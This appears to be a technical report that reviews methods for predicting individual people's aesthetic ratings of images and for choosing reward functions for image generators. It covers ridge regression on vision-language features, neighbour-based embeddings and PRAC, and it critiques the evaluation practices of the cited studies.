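The earlier example included pictures D (half 9s, half 3s) and E (all 6.5). Nine raters in ten give a third picture, F, an 8, and the other gives it a 2.

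| Reward | D | E | F | Picture chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 6.5 | 7.4 | F |
| 5th percentile | 3 | 6.5 | 2 | E |
| 20th percentile | 3 | 6.5 | 8 | F |
| 90th percentile | 9 | 6.5 | 8 | D |
| Share of ratings at 6 or above | 50% | 100% | 90% | E |
| Share of ratings at 9 or above | 50% | 0% | 0% | D |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 3 | 6.5 | 5.6 | E |

A reward based on a low quantile of the ratings depends on the people who like a picture least, so it rejects D. The choice of percentile determines how small a minority can lower a picture's score. One rater in ten dislikes F, which lowers its score at the 5th percentile but not at the 20th. This kind of reward suits a picture that everyone has to look at, such as a poster in a waiting room.

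Scoring pictures by their share of ratings above 6 favours pictures that nobody minds. Raising the threshold to 9 favours pictures that some people love, however much others dislike them. The higher threshold makes sense when a service shows several pictures and lets the user pick one.

A penalty on spread also works against D. It can even lower a picture's reward when some raters like it more and none like it less, because unusually high scores widen a distribution just as unusually low ones do. If a tenth of E's raters raised their scores from 6.5 to 10, E's mean would rise to 6.85, but its standard deviation would rise from 0 to 1.05, so its reward would fall from 6.5 to 5.8.

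None of these rewards requires a new kind of model. Z-Reward calculates an expected score by multiplying each score from 1 to 5 by its predicted probability and adding the results. Replacing the scores below a threshold with 0 and those above it with 1 gives the predicted share of ratings above the threshold. A developer can pass the gradient of this share back to the generator in the same way.

Whether a reward should penalize spread depends on the spread's source. A penalty is a reasonable precaution against model uncertainty, because a model is more likely to overrate images whose ratings it predicts poorly. But when the spread comes from disagreement between people, the same penalty steers the generator away from images they disagree about, so a developer who does not know the source may suppress minority tastes while trying to avoid errors.

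Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, tried cautious rewards of this kind on text. Their model starts from random noise and refines it into a score, much as an image generator refines noise into a picture. Repeating the process gives a distribution of scores that can have several peaks, unlike a normal distribution. The predicted distributions had more distinct peaks where repeated human ratings showed more disagreement. The model made better decisions when it declined to judge uncertain cases, and also when it ranked answers by a lower confidence bound, which marks down answers with uncertain scores. For ordinary scoring, Wang and colleagues still used the mean.

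Even a perfect prediction of how ratings are distributed is a poor guide to any one viewer's rating. If a model correctly predicts that half of people will give a picture a 1 and half a 5, its earth mover's distance is 0 from the group's histogram but 0.447 from each person's own rating. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if a model ignores who is looking, its average error for the group can never be larger than its average error for the individuals in it.

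Separate rating distributions for each picture don't show whether the same people like different pictures. Suppose another picture, G, has the same histogram as D. If the people who like D are the ones who dislike G, offering both pictures lets everyone choose one they rate 9. If the same people like both, the other half of the audience rates either choice a 3. Only ratings that identify the rater can distinguish these cases.

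## Predicting one person's ratings from a few examples

A new user of an image generator might be willing to rate only ten pictures. A modern vision model describes each picture with a thousand or more numbers, called features. Infinitely many ways of weighting these features would reproduce the ten ratings exactly, but most of them would predict the eleventh badly. Every method of predicting one person's ratings therefore assumes something about taste, so that less has to be learned from the ratings.

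The simplest method assumes that each person's taste is close to the average. A developer trains a model on average ratings, then fine-tunes it on the few ratings the person has given. Yang and colleagues tried this with 40 people when they introduced PARA. Before fine-tuning, the model's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.681 with those people's ratings. Fine-tuning on ten ratings from each person left the correlation at 0.681, and using a hundred raised it only to 0.695.

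Researchers have since found ways to learn more from the same ratings, mostly using photographs and paintings. This report later discusses models that learn from choices between generated images, together with the generators they steer.

### An average score with a personal offset

*Personalized Image Aesthetics*, the 2017 paper that introduced FLICKR-AES, narrowed the task to predicting how far a person departs from the average. These departures turned out to depend on a picture's content and on aesthetic attributes such as lighting and colour, which makes them predictable:

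predicted rating = average score of the picture + this person's offset for this kind of picture

Suppose a model that predicts average ratings gives a colour photograph 3.4 and a black-and-white one 3.2. A new user has so far rated black-and-white photographs about half a point above the average and colour ones about level with it. Adjusting for this changes the predictions to 3.4 and 3.7, so the black-and-white photograph now ranks higher. The model doesn't need this user's ratings to learn that blurred photographs look bad, because the average score already reflects that.

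The offset has to vary from picture to picture, because a constant one would correct only for generosity.

### Pairing image attributes with personal traits

PIAA-MIR (2022) and PIAA-ICI (2024) add facts about the person, such as age, education and personality. They assume that people with similar traits like similar things. In its simplest form, the idea is a table of weights W, with one weight for each pairing of a trait a with an image attribute q:

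predicted rating = average score + Σ W(j, k) · a(j) · q(k)

If people with art training tend to rate abstract pictures higher than other people do, the weight for that pairing becomes positive during model training. The actual models use neural networks instead of the table. According to Chen and colleagues, PIAA-ICI builds one graph of the image's attributes and another of the person's traits, then computes interactions within each graph and between the two.

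The number of pairings grows quickly. Hayashi and colleagues described each person with 114 numbers and each picture with 45 measurements, such as contrast and symmetry, which makes 5,130 pairings. They trained both models on other people's ratings and then fine-tuned them for each target person on 100 ratings, with about 50 more to decide when to stop. The table gives the average Spearman correlation within each person's ratings:

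| | Art | Landscape | Fashion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the average | 0.468 | 0.467 | 0.337 |
| PIAA-MIR | 0.527 | 0.483 | 0.361 |
| PIAA-ICI | 0.539 | 0.504 | 0.366 |
| Rough limit for a model of the average | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Rough limit for a model of one person's taste | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

The limits come from the agreement figures given earlier for the same dataset, not from the study. The limit for a model of the average rating is the square root of the agreement between two people, and the limit for a model of one person is the square root of that person's agreement with themselves. Both are approximate because differences in how generously people rate also affect agreement.

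For art and landscapes, the model that predicts average ratings is already close to the limit of how well average ratings can predict one person's, so improving it further would barely improve predictions for individuals. The personal models exceed that limit but remain far below their own.

### Starting points that adapt quickly

Meta-learning prepares a model for fine-tuning in advance. The developer treats each training user as a rehearsal, by fine-tuning the model on a few of that user's ratings and measuring its error on the rest. Training then adjusts the starting parameters θ to make the error after fine-tuning as small as possible:

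minimize over θ: Σ rest_u( θ − η · ∇few_u(θ) )

Here few_u is the error on the few ratings from user u, rest_u is the error on that user's other ratings, and η is the size of the fine-tuning step. The method assumes that new users differ from one another in much the same ways as the training users.

Jooyeol Yun and Jaegul Choo (2024) used task vectors instead. A task vector is the change in a model's parameters when a developer fine-tunes it on a particular dataset. Their method takes such vectors from several datasets of average ratings and adds them in different proportions for each person:

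θ_person = θ_0 + λ_1 τ_1 + λ_2 τ_2 + …

The vectors τ are the same for everyone, so the person's ratings only have to determine the proportions λ.

### One regression per person

Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, fit a separate model to each person using only that person's ratings. They assume that a large multimodal language model already computes features that matter to taste, and that a weighted sum of those features is enough to predict a rating.

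They give the model a picture with the instruction "Assess the aesthetics of this image" but ignore its answer. Instead they record its hidden states, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, at one layer near the middle. Averaging these over the text tokens gives a single list of features for each picture. Ridge regression then finds the person's weights w by minimizing

‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖²

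where y contains the person's ratings and each row of X contains the features of one rated picture. The first term is the squared error and the second is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, many sets of weights would fit perfectly, but with it there is a single best set.

Ridge regression's penalty makes predictions less extreme when there are few ratings and has less effect as ratings accumulate. Suppose a person's ratings rise by half a point per unit of one feature, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With α = 10, ridge regression sets the feature's weight at 0.5 × 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.25 for 10 ratings and 0.5 × 100 / (100 + 10) = 0.45 for 100. Ryu and Yanaka chose α separately for each person from 13 values between 0.001 and 1,000, by checking how well each one predicted ratings left out of the fit.

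They tested 200 people from PARA and 200 from LAPIS, with 50 new pictures per person. These are the average correlations, using the 4-billion-parameter version of the model Qwen3-VL for every method except PIAA-ICI:

| Method | Ratings per person | PARA (photographs) | LAPIS (artworks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for a score | 0 | 0.570 | 0.176 |
| Few-shot prompting | 10 | 0.197 | 0.221 |
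| LoRA fine-tuning | 10 | 0.581 | 0.188 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 100 | 0.578 | 0.153 |
| Ridge regression | 10 | 0.401 | 0.390 |
| Ridge regression | 100 | 0.611 | 0.568 |
| PIAA-ICI, trained first on PARA | 100 | 0.620 | 0.206 |

On photographs, ridge regression with 100 ratings nearly matched PIAA-ICI, which had also learned from 238 other people's ratings of 12,204 pictures. On artworks, ridge regression did far better than PIAA-ICI, which was fine-tuned on the same 100 artwork ratings but whose earlier training on photographs did not transfer. The problem is this transfer more than the model's design, since PIAA-ICI scored 0.682 on LAPIS when Chen and colleagues trained it on artworks, though they tested it on people whose ratings were in the training data.

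Few-shot prompting means showing the model ten pictures with the person's ratings and asking it to rate another. For 153 of the 200 people from PARA, the correlation was undefined, nearly always because the model gave all 50 test pictures the same score. The correlation of 0.197 therefore describes only the other 47 people.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a small set of added parameters while the rest of the model stays fixed. It may have failed on artworks because it trains the model to produce the right rating as text. When the true rating is 5, this training does not treat 4 as a closer answer than 1. Ryu and Yanaka acknowledge that a training method more suited to numbers might do better.

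With only ten ratings, ridge regression did worse on photographs than asking the model for a score. Ridge regression starts with no information about what most people like, so it has to learn both shared taste and the person's own taste from those ten ratings. On artworks, the model's scores were so poor that ridge regression beat them even with ten ratings. Some of the 0.611 for photographs also reflects shared taste, and the next section describes a control that measures how much.

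Ryu and Yanaka also tried reducing the features to 11 named attributes, such as vivid colour, lighting and symmetry, before fitting each person's weights. The correlation fell only slightly for photographs, from 0.611 to 0.597, but for artworks it fell from 0.568 to 0.468. A model that relies on attributes like these will therefore miss part of what makes people differ over art.

### Borrowing from similar people

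The predictor that Maerten and colleagues trained on PAMELA assumes that a newcomer's taste resembles a blend of tastes already in the training data. It combines five kinds of information:

- the picture and its prompt, which an existing model, SigLIP2, turns into features
- a description of the picture's content and style, written out in words
- a description of the person, such as age and gender, also in words
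- a user embedding for each person in the training data

A second existing model turns the written descriptions into features. Training does not change either model. A small network combines everything into one predicted rating, and training adjusts this network and the table of user embeddings to reduce the squared error. The instructions asked raters to consider both how beautiful a picture was and how much they liked it, so the predicted rating reflects both.

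A newcomer has no entry in the table. The predictor therefore builds a visual profile of each person by averaging the features v of the pictures they have rated, with their ratings r as weights:

profile = Σ r_i v_i / Σ r_i

It then finds the K training users with the most similar profiles and mixes their embeddings. The similarity s is the cosine of the angle between two profiles, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A softmax turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1:

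w_n = exp(s_n / τ) / Σ exp(s_j / τ)

The constant τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the closest match dominates. Suppose τ is 0.1, K is 3 and each embedding has only two numbers:

| Neighbour | Similarity | exp(s / 0.1) | Weight | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 8,103 | 0.574 | (1.0, 0.2) |
| Ben | 0.85 | 4,915 | 0.348 | (0.4, 0.8) |
| Cleo | 0.70 | 1,097 | 0.078 | (−0.6, 0.5) |

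The newcomer's first number is 0.574 × 1.0 + 0.348 × 0.4 − 0.078 × 0.6 = 0.67, and the second is 0.43. The network then uses (0.67, 0.43) like any other user embedding.

The profile is the weakest part of this design, because even a low rating pulls it towards the picture. If someone gives three neon-coloured pictures a 2 each and one watercolour a 5, the neon pictures make up 6/11 of the profile, although this person dislikes them. With 15 ratings, a profile can depend as much on which pictures the person happened to see as on what they liked. Subtracting the person's average rating before weighting would move the profile away from pictures they disliked.

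Maerten and colleagues tested the predictor on 27 unseen users, with 15 ratings from each and K = 5. Its average Spearman correlation within a user's ratings was 0.451, compared with 0.402 for HPSv3, the best of the pooled models. Its pairwise accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3. Leaving out pairs that a person had rated almost the same raised the predictor's accuracy to nearly 80%, so many of its errors were on pairs where the person had little preference.

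The advantage over HPSv3 depends on the settings, which the researchers compared on the test data. The best reported result used 15 ratings and 5 neighbours. With 5 ratings and 5 neighbours, the correlation was 0.383, below HPSv3's. With 20 or 25 ratings, it was about 0.42, lower than with 15. Extra ratings should not make a new user harder to predict, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

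It is also unclear whether mixing neighbours' embeddings to predict an unseen user's ratings produced the gain. Removing the user embeddings lowered the average correlation across PAMELA, PARA and LAPIS from 0.556 to 0.508 for seen users, but raised it from 0.498 to 0.532 for unseen users. The embeddings evidently capture something about the users they were trained on, but mixing them made predictions for unseen users worse. The predictor may beat HPSv3 on unseen users mainly because it was trained on the same kinds of pictures, rated on the same slider.

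### Choosing the pictures and the neighbours

We learn more about a person's taste from some ratings than from others. If nearly everyone likes a photograph, we learn little from a new user liking it too. *Personalized Image Aesthetic Assessment via Preference-rich Sample Mining and Cohort Merging* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAC, a system built around this idea that also borrows information from people similar to the user.

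PRAC starts from a multimodal language model trained, like DeQA-Score, to predict a group's ratings as probabilities of five rating words. It gives each candidate picture a score for how informative a rating of it would be:

informativeness = 0.7 × σ + 0.3 × KL(prediction for this person's profile ‖ prediction for the public)

The standard deviation σ of the predicted distribution measures how much people are likely to disagree about a picture. The KL divergence measures how far the prediction moves when the prompt describes the person's age, personality and photography experience. PRAC fine-tunes on the person's ratings of the highest-scoring pictures. A wide predicted distribution can also come from noise or model uncertainty, so some chosen pictures may reveal less about the person's taste than their scores suggest.

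Next, PRAC compares the newcomer with training users, each of whom already has a small personal set of LoRA parameters. It measures how sensitive the model's predictions of each person's ratings are to each parameter, and counts two people as similar if their patterns of sensitivity match. It then picks six training users who resemble the newcomer without duplicating one another, by maximizing

0.5 × (similarity to the newcomer) − 0.5 × (similarity among those chosen)

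where each term is a sum over the group. Suppose it could pick only two, and Ana, Ben and Cleo have similarities to the newcomer of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80. Ana and Ben are nearly identical to each other (0.95), while Ana and Cleo are not (0.50). Counting each pair once, Ana and Ben score 0.5 × 1.78 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.415, and Ana and Cleo score 0.5 × 1.70 − 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.60. PRAC would choose Ana and Cleo. The newcomer's model is a weighted average of the chosen users' parameters, with more weight on those most like the newcomer.

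Removing each component in turn shows where the gains come from:

| | PARA, 10 ratings | PARA, 100 ratings | FLICKR-AES, 10 ratings | FLICKR-AES, 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on random pictures | 0.634 | 0.672 | 0.644 | 0.672 |
| Fine-tuning on chosen pictures | 0.640 | 0.701 | 0.661 | 0.717 |
| Chosen pictures and merged neighbours (full PRAC) | 0.707 | 0.733 | 0.692 | 0.778 |

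With only ten ratings from the person, most of the improvement comes from the neighbours. Choosing pictures helps more when there are a hundred ratings, but that gain could be partly an artefact. If the test uses the pictures left after selection, selection makes the test easier by removing the most divisive ones. The FLICKR-AES test users had rated only 105 to 171 pictures each, so choosing 100 would leave just 5 to 71 others.

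Older methods were tested on the same 37 FLICKR-AES users, so their scores can be compared with PRAC's. With ten and a hundred ratings respectively, the 2017 offset method scored 0.513 and 0.524, a 2020 meta-learning method scored 0.561 and 0.669, and Yun and Choo's task vectors scored 0.668 and 0.748. PRAC scored highest, with 0.692 and 0.778. Some of the progress comes from better image models, since plain fine-tuning of PRAC's base model on random pictures already equals or beats the meta-learning method.

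None of these figures is comparable with Ryu and Yanaka's 0.611 on PARA, because the test users and data splits differ. On PARA, PRAC improves on the unadjusted average model from the start of this section by about 0.03 with ten ratings and 0.05 with a hundred.

### Ratings of one kind of picture, predictions for another

A person's ratings are most useful for predicting how they will rate similar pictures. Ryu and Yanaka divided the LAPIS artworks into abstract and figurative groups, fitted each person's regression to one group and tested it on the other. The correlations fell sharply whichever group was used for fitting, and were only slightly better than those from prompting or LoRA. The same feature may matter differently in the two kinds of art, or the regression may mostly capture which kind a person prefers, which doesn't help rank pictures of a single kind.

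Hayashi and colleagues tried the same thing across art, fashion and landscapes, using PIAA-ICI. A model trained on one domain had an average correlation of only 0.145 in another. The best adaptation technique raised this to 0.280 by aligning the statistics of the two domains' features, without using any ratings from the new domain. Training in the new domain gave 0.470.

Hayashi and colleagues interpret the 0.280 as evidence that personal taste partly transfers to a new domain. But their underlying model of average ratings was also trained only on the original domain, so the improvement may partly come from recovering shared taste. A model of average ratings trained on the new domain reached 0.424 without any ratings from the person. For a developer adding a new kind of picture, collecting ratings of it from many people would probably help more than transferring each user's history.

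### Whether to start from the average

Most of these methods begin with a model of the average, and Chen and colleagues question whether that is necessary. The theorem of theirs mentioned earlier, that a model which ignores who is looking never has a larger average error for a group than for its members, can be written as

| p − (1/n) Σ s_i | ≤ (1/n) Σ | p − s_i |

Here p is the model's prediction for a picture, and s_1 to s_n are the ratings from n people. If p is 3 and two people rate the picture 1 and 5, the left side is 0 and the right side is 2, because errors in opposite directions cancel only on the left. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model trained on individual ratings should also predict averages well, without separate training on them.

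If a model takes raters' traits as input, each person is a point in a space of traits, and every group average lies between those points. For example, a single rater might be 100% female and 0% male, while a group of 25 might be 56% female and 44% male. A model trained on group averages has to extrapolate to predict an individual's ratings, whereas a model trained on individuals only has to interpolate to predict a group's, which is usually easier.

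They tested this with a version of NIMA that takes traits as input. The test used new pictures but the same people as in training:

| Trained on | PARA averages | PARA individuals | LAPIS averages | LAPIS individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of all raters | 0.883 | 0.514 | 0.808 | 0.392 |
| Averages of random subgroups | 0.875 | 0.650 | 0.807 | 0.434 |
| Individual ratings | 0.844 | 0.708 | 0.787 | 0.673 |

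Training on individuals makes the model slightly less accurate at predicting average ratings but much more accurate at predicting individual ones. Chen and colleagues propose a compromise, shown in the middle row. For each picture, they repeatedly draw a random subgroup, from two raters up to all of them, and train on that subgroup's average traits and ratings. The averages for two raters are closer to individual values than the averages for 25 are, so the model has to extrapolate less.

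Chen and colleagues report the increase from 0.514 to 0.650 on PARA as a 20.9% improvement, but they divide by the new figure. Relative to the old one, it is 26%. This is also the most favourable case. Ordinary NIMA, without traits, scored 0.570 on the same individuals, so part of the gain only reverses the drop caused by adding traits. PIAA-ICI improved only from 0.578 to 0.596. Chen and colleagues also note that the extrapolation argument does not apply to people outside the training data, for whom models trained on averages and on individuals performed about equally well.

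Starting from average ratings seems to add nothing when individual ratings are plentiful. Chen and colleagues trained PIAA-MIR on individual ratings with and without earlier training on averages, and it scored 0.741 on PARA either way. On LAPIS it did slightly better without the earlier training (0.711 against 0.700). Those experiments used every training rating from every user. Ryu and Yanaka's regression used only ten ratings from one person, with no model of the average, and its predictions for photographs were worse.

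A developer could combine the two by fitting ridge regression to the difference between a person's ratings and the predicted average. The penalty would then pull uncertain predictions towards the predicted average for each picture. This is the 2017 offset method with much better features.

### What demographic traits add

Traits are appealing because a service can ask for them before the user has rated anything. Chen and colleagues used a Gini index to measure how well each trait separates raters into groups with different scores, where lower values mean clearer separation. Education separated raters best, at 0.461 for PARA and 0.423 for LAPIS. Gender was the worst of PARA's traits, at 0.677, and among the worst in LAPIS, at 0.770.

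These figures are hard to interpret because two groups can differ simply by one giving higher scores, even if both rank the pictures in the same order. Some groups were also very small, such as people with only primary education (0.9% of the LAPIS data) and those with a doctorate (1.5%).

Ryu and Yanaka ran PIAA-ICI on PARA with and without traits and recorded both R² and the Spearman correlation. R² measures how close the predicted ratings are to the real ones. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the person's average. The Spearman correlation measures only how well the predicted ranking of the pictures matches the real one. Adding traits raised R² from 0.392 to 0.424, but the correlation went from 0.620 to 0.619. Traits helped predict how high a person's ratings would be but did not improve the prediction of which pictures they would prefer.

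Other results suggest that information about a person's traits has a small effect on ranking. In the original PARA tests, adding personality traits raised the correlation from 0.681 to 0.691 before any fine-tuning. Removing demographic information from the PAMELA predictor lowered its correlation for unseen users by 0.008. Hayashi and colleagues gave three large models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Flash (all since superseded), each person's traits but none of their ratings. The models' correlations averaged between 0.24 and 0.28, well below the 0.424 of a model that used no information about the rater.

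Demographic information is more useful for checking which groups' ratings a model predicts poorly. Chen and colleagues left out one group at a time during training and then predicted its members' ratings. The correlation for individuals ranged from 0.448 to 0.590 on PARA and from 0.111 to 0.573 on LAPIS, depending on the group and the model. On LAPIS, predictions of group averages were worst for older people, those with a doctorate or only primary education, and those with the most experience of art, though estimates for the smallest groups are unreliable.

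A user's own account of their taste may be more informative than their age or education. *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026) describes a system that interviews users about their taste. The next section covers how well it predicts their ratings.

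## Checking that a model has learned a person's taste

A model can predict someone's ratings fairly well without having learned anything about that person's taste. It may have learned what most people like or that this person rates everything highly, or it may have seen the test pictures during training. These shortcuts raise the usual accuracy measures but don't help an image generator tailor images to a particular user, so researchers need tests that rule them out.

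### Correlations within each person

Suppose Mia and Tom rate the same three pictures out of 10. Mia gives high scores, Tom gives low ones, and they rank the pictures in opposite orders. One model correctly predicts each person's ranking but not how high or low their scores are overall, while another predicts the overall level correctly but reverses each ranking.

| | Mia's pictures 1, 2, 3 | Tom's pictures 1, 2, 3 | Correlation over all six ratings | Average correlation within each person |
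|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 9, 8, 7 | 2, 3, 4 | – | – |
| Right order, wrong level | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Right level, reversed order | 7, 8, 9 | 4, 3, 2 | 0.54 | −1 |

A developer who pooled all six ratings would choose the second model, which would show each person their least favourite picture first. Pooling gives a model credit for predicting that Mia's scores are higher than Tom's, which doesn't help decide what to show either of them. Calculating the Spearman correlation separately for each person and then averaging the results removes this credit.

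Ryu and Yanaka point out that the original tests on PARA pooled people in this way. The small improvement from adding personality traits may therefore reflect how generously people rate instead of their taste. Chen and colleagues don't specify which kind of correlation they report, so part of their large gain from training on individual ratings could have the same cause.

Ryu and Yanaka tested how much a language model's predictions of people's photograph ratings would improve if they corrected only the average level of its scores for each person. They subtracted the model's average error on 100 of a person's ratings from its scores for that person. This improved R² from −1.28 to −0.67 but left the correlation within each person at 0.570.

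Some measures reward the right level even when researchers calculate them one person at a time. Hayashi and colleagues reported the concordance correlation alongside Spearman's:

concordance = 2 · cov(x, y) / ( var(x) + var(y) + (mean(x) − mean(y))² )

If a model's predictions have a perfect increasing linear relationship with a person's ratings, and the same mean but half the standard deviation, the ordinary correlation is 1 and the concordance correlation is 0.8. A difference between the means lowers the concordance further.

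Averaged over art, fashion and landscapes, the personal model raised the Spearman correlation from 0.424 to 0.470 (11%) compared with a model that predicts the average rating. It raised concordance from 0.281 to 0.423 (51%). Much of what the personal model learned was therefore how each person uses the rating scale. That helps a service that hides every picture with a predicted rating below 5, but not one that only ranks pictures for a single user.

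### The same model trained on average ratings

Correlations within each person still mix shared and private taste. To separate the two, researchers can retrain the model on average ratings and see how much accuracy it loses.

Ryu and Yanaka did this with their ridge regressions. They kept each person's pictures and the features from Qwen3-VL 4B but replaced the person's ratings with the average ratings of the same pictures. They then tested both versions on the person's own ratings of 50 new pictures:

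| Trained on | Photographs, 10 ratings | Photographs, 100 ratings | Artworks, 10 ratings | Artworks, 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's ratings | 0.401 | 0.611 | 0.390 | 0.568 |
| Average ratings | 0.447 | 0.603 | 0.338 | 0.420 |

On photographs, almost all of the 0.611 comes from shared taste. With only ten pictures, average ratings predict a person's preferences better than the person's own ratings do, probably because an average of about 25 ratings is much less noisy than a single one. R² is misleading here because its rise from 0.057 with average ratings to 0.362 with personal ones comes mostly from the personal version learning the right overall level for that person's ratings.

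Personal ratings matter when predicting taste in artworks. For one LAPIS user, the version of the model trained on average ratings favoured finely detailed drawings, while the personal version correctly favoured colourful and abstract works and gave low scores to realistic portraits.

Ryu and Yanaka found the same pattern in all five language models they tried. Personal ratings added about 0.15 on artworks with each model, but on photographs the difference ranged from −0.005 to 0.008. When Ryu and Yanaka resampled the 200 users 2,000 times, personal ratings did better on artworks in every resample.

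This control may still be too easy to beat, because it learns the average from only 100 pictures, while a service would have average ratings for thousands. When Ryu and Yanaka fitted a regression to the averages for PARA's whole training set, its predictions correlated at 0.913 with the average ratings of new photographs. They did not report how well this regression predicted individuals' ratings, but it might have beaten the personal version on photographs.

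The weak result on photographs could also mean that PARA's users have little individual taste to learn, because their ratings follow the average more closely than LAPIS users' ratings do. Ryu and Yanaka therefore repeated the test on the 50 PARA users who agreed least with the average. With the model Gemma 3 4B, personal ratings gave 0.463 and average ratings 0.422, a gain of 0.041. The same model gained only 0.007 on the main sample of 200 users.

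So the method can learn unusual taste in photographs, although the average still predicts these people moderately well. Researchers who repeat this test should use separate ratings to identify the unusual users. Otherwise they will also pick people whose test ratings differ from the average by chance, which unfairly disadvantages the average version.

### Pairs on which people disagree

If Mia prefers picture A and Tom prefers picture B, a pooled model, which makes the same prediction for everyone, has to be right for one and wrong for the other. It scores exactly 50% on a set of such pairs, so a model that scores higher must be using information about the individual viewer.

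Maerten and colleagues tested the PAMELA predictor on pairs of pictures in their test set that users disagreed about. It picked the picture the user preferred 61.4% of the time for users seen in training (71,700 judgments) and 55.2% of the time for unseen users (13,000 judgments).

No model could come close to 100% on these pairs, because some of the disagreements are noise. Under the assumptions used earlier to calculate limits from the Vienna ratings, a perfect model of each person's stable taste would get about 79% of such pairs right for abstract paintings and 74% for faces. By that standard, the predictor has learned a fair amount about seen users and not much about unseen ones.

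However, the 50% baseline holds only if the test weights both sides equally. If ten people prefer A and five prefer B, and the test counts all fifteen, a pooled model that picks A is right 67% of the time. Maerten and colleagues do not mention balancing the sides, and they did not run HPSv3 or any other pooled model on these pairs to confirm that it scores 50%.

The most direct check would be to run the same predictor with no information about the user. The closest they come is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which they removed one input at a time. These are the pairwise accuracies on PAMELA, PARA and LAPIS together:

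| Version | Seen users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| Full predictor | 73.1% | 70.6% |
| Without demographic information | 73.8% | 70.3% |
| Without user embeddings | 71.2% | 71.9% |

In the table, as in the correlations given earlier, user embeddings help with seen users but not with unseen ones. Every version uses demographic information, user embeddings or both, and the table covers all pairs, not just the disputed ones. The 55.2% could therefore come from demographic information or unbalanced pairs, so it is weak evidence that the predictor can learn a newcomer's taste from 15 ratings.

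Maerten and colleagues made predictions without any user information, by leaving out the embedding and setting the demographic input to zero, but compared them only with average ratings. The pairwise accuracy of these predictions was 68.0%, almost the same as HPSv3's 67.7%. This slightly favours personalization, since it suggests that the predictor's lead over HPSv3 on individual ratings does not come from being better at predicting the average. But a network trained with user information may work poorly when that input is blank. Retraining it without user information and scoring it against the same individuals would settle whether personalization explains the lead.

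### Close calls

The PAMELA predictor's accuracy for unseen users rose from 66.3% to nearly 80% as Maerten and colleagues dropped pairs with close ratings. They raised the minimum gap between ratings step by step, up to the distance between neighbouring labels on the slider, such as "fair" and "good".

Any model of similar quality should show a rise of about this size. The predictor's scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.47 with each unseen user's ratings. If ratings are normally distributed, a model with this correlation should get about 66% of all pairs right, and about 79% of the third of pairs with the largest gaps.

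The higher figure fairly describes how often the model is right when a person has a clear preference, but it does not show that the model has learned that person's taste. HPSv3's accuracy also rose as the threshold increased, and the gap between the two models widened only slightly. People often have a clear preference because one picture is plainly worse than the other, so dropping close calls can shift a test towards measuring shared taste. A more informative test would drop close calls from the disputed pairs, leaving those on which two people have clear and opposite preferences.

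### Pictures the model has already seen

Information about the test ratings can also leak into training when a personal model starts from a model of average ratings, as Chen and colleagues explain. Researchers usually split the data by picture for the average model and by person for the personal one. The test people are then new, but the average model may have already learned the average ratings of the pictures they rate.

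Leakage is worse if those averages include the test person's own ratings. Suppose taste is as private as it was for the abstract paintings in Vienna. With five ratings per picture, as in FLICKR-AES, a person's ratings would correlate at 0.30 with the average of the other four ratings but at 0.59 with the average of all five. A model could reach the higher correlation by memorizing averages. With 25 ratings per picture, as in PARA, the correlations would be 0.40 and 0.47.

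Hayashi and colleagues excluded their test people from the average model's training, but they do not mention holding out any pictures. The model could therefore have learned from other people's ratings of the test pictures, which may be why it came so close to its theoretical limit for art and landscapes. The personal models started from this same average model, so the comparison between the personal and average models is more trustworthy than either score alone.

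An image generator makes a new picture every time, so testing a reward model on pictures that were also in its training data overstates how well the model will work with a generator. PAMELA splits its data in a way that avoids this problem.

### When a model beats a second rating

Even a perfect model of someone's taste would make errors, because people do not always rate a picture the same way. Yoshia Abe, Tatsuya Daikoku and Yasuo Kuniyoshi (2026) compared models with people's own second ratings in *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment*.

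Thirty people rated 300 photographs from PARA on a scale from 1 to 5, in half-point steps. A language model then interviewed each person by text, asking 35 questions about things like the subjects they like, whether a picture has ever given them goosebumps, and what they avoid in everyday life. A second language model analysed the answers during the interview, and the interviewer chose its questions based on earlier answers.

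The prediction system starts with a network trained on PARA's average ratings and fine-tuned on the person's own. A language model reads the interview analysis, looks at photographs whose ratings a simple regression predicted badly, and describes new features that might explain the errors. Another language model scores how well each description fits each photograph. A final model combines these scores with the network's prediction.

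The researchers tested the system on 45 photographs per person that they had kept out of the personal training. They used the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the predicted and real ratings:

| Predictor | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.561 |
| Full system | 0.549 |
| Full system without the interview | 0.552 |

The full system improved on the network by about 2%, which was statistically significant (p = 0.033). Without the interview, the improvement was not significant (p = 0.13), and Abe and colleagues conclude that the interview was crucial. But the interview reduced the error by only 0.003, and they do not report a direct test of that difference. The choice of final model mattered more. Of ten versions with the interview, two beat the network and seven did significantly worse.

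The system's advantage was largest for photographs that people rated 5, where it reduced the error by 21% on average. A generator should aim for pictures like these, but only 59 of the 1,350 ratings were 5s. Grouping photographs by their real ratings also favours whichever model tends to predict higher scores for the top group. Grouping them by predicted rating would better show what a user would gain.

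More than two weeks later, the participants rated the 45 test photographs again. Their second ratings differed from their first by more than the predictions of either the network or the full system did. For each participant, five others also studied that person's 255 other ratings and the interview analysis, then predicted the 45 test ratings. Their predictions were the least accurate of all, and the errors leaned towards their own ratings. The full system and the network alone were each more accurate than the best of the five for 22 of the 30 participants.

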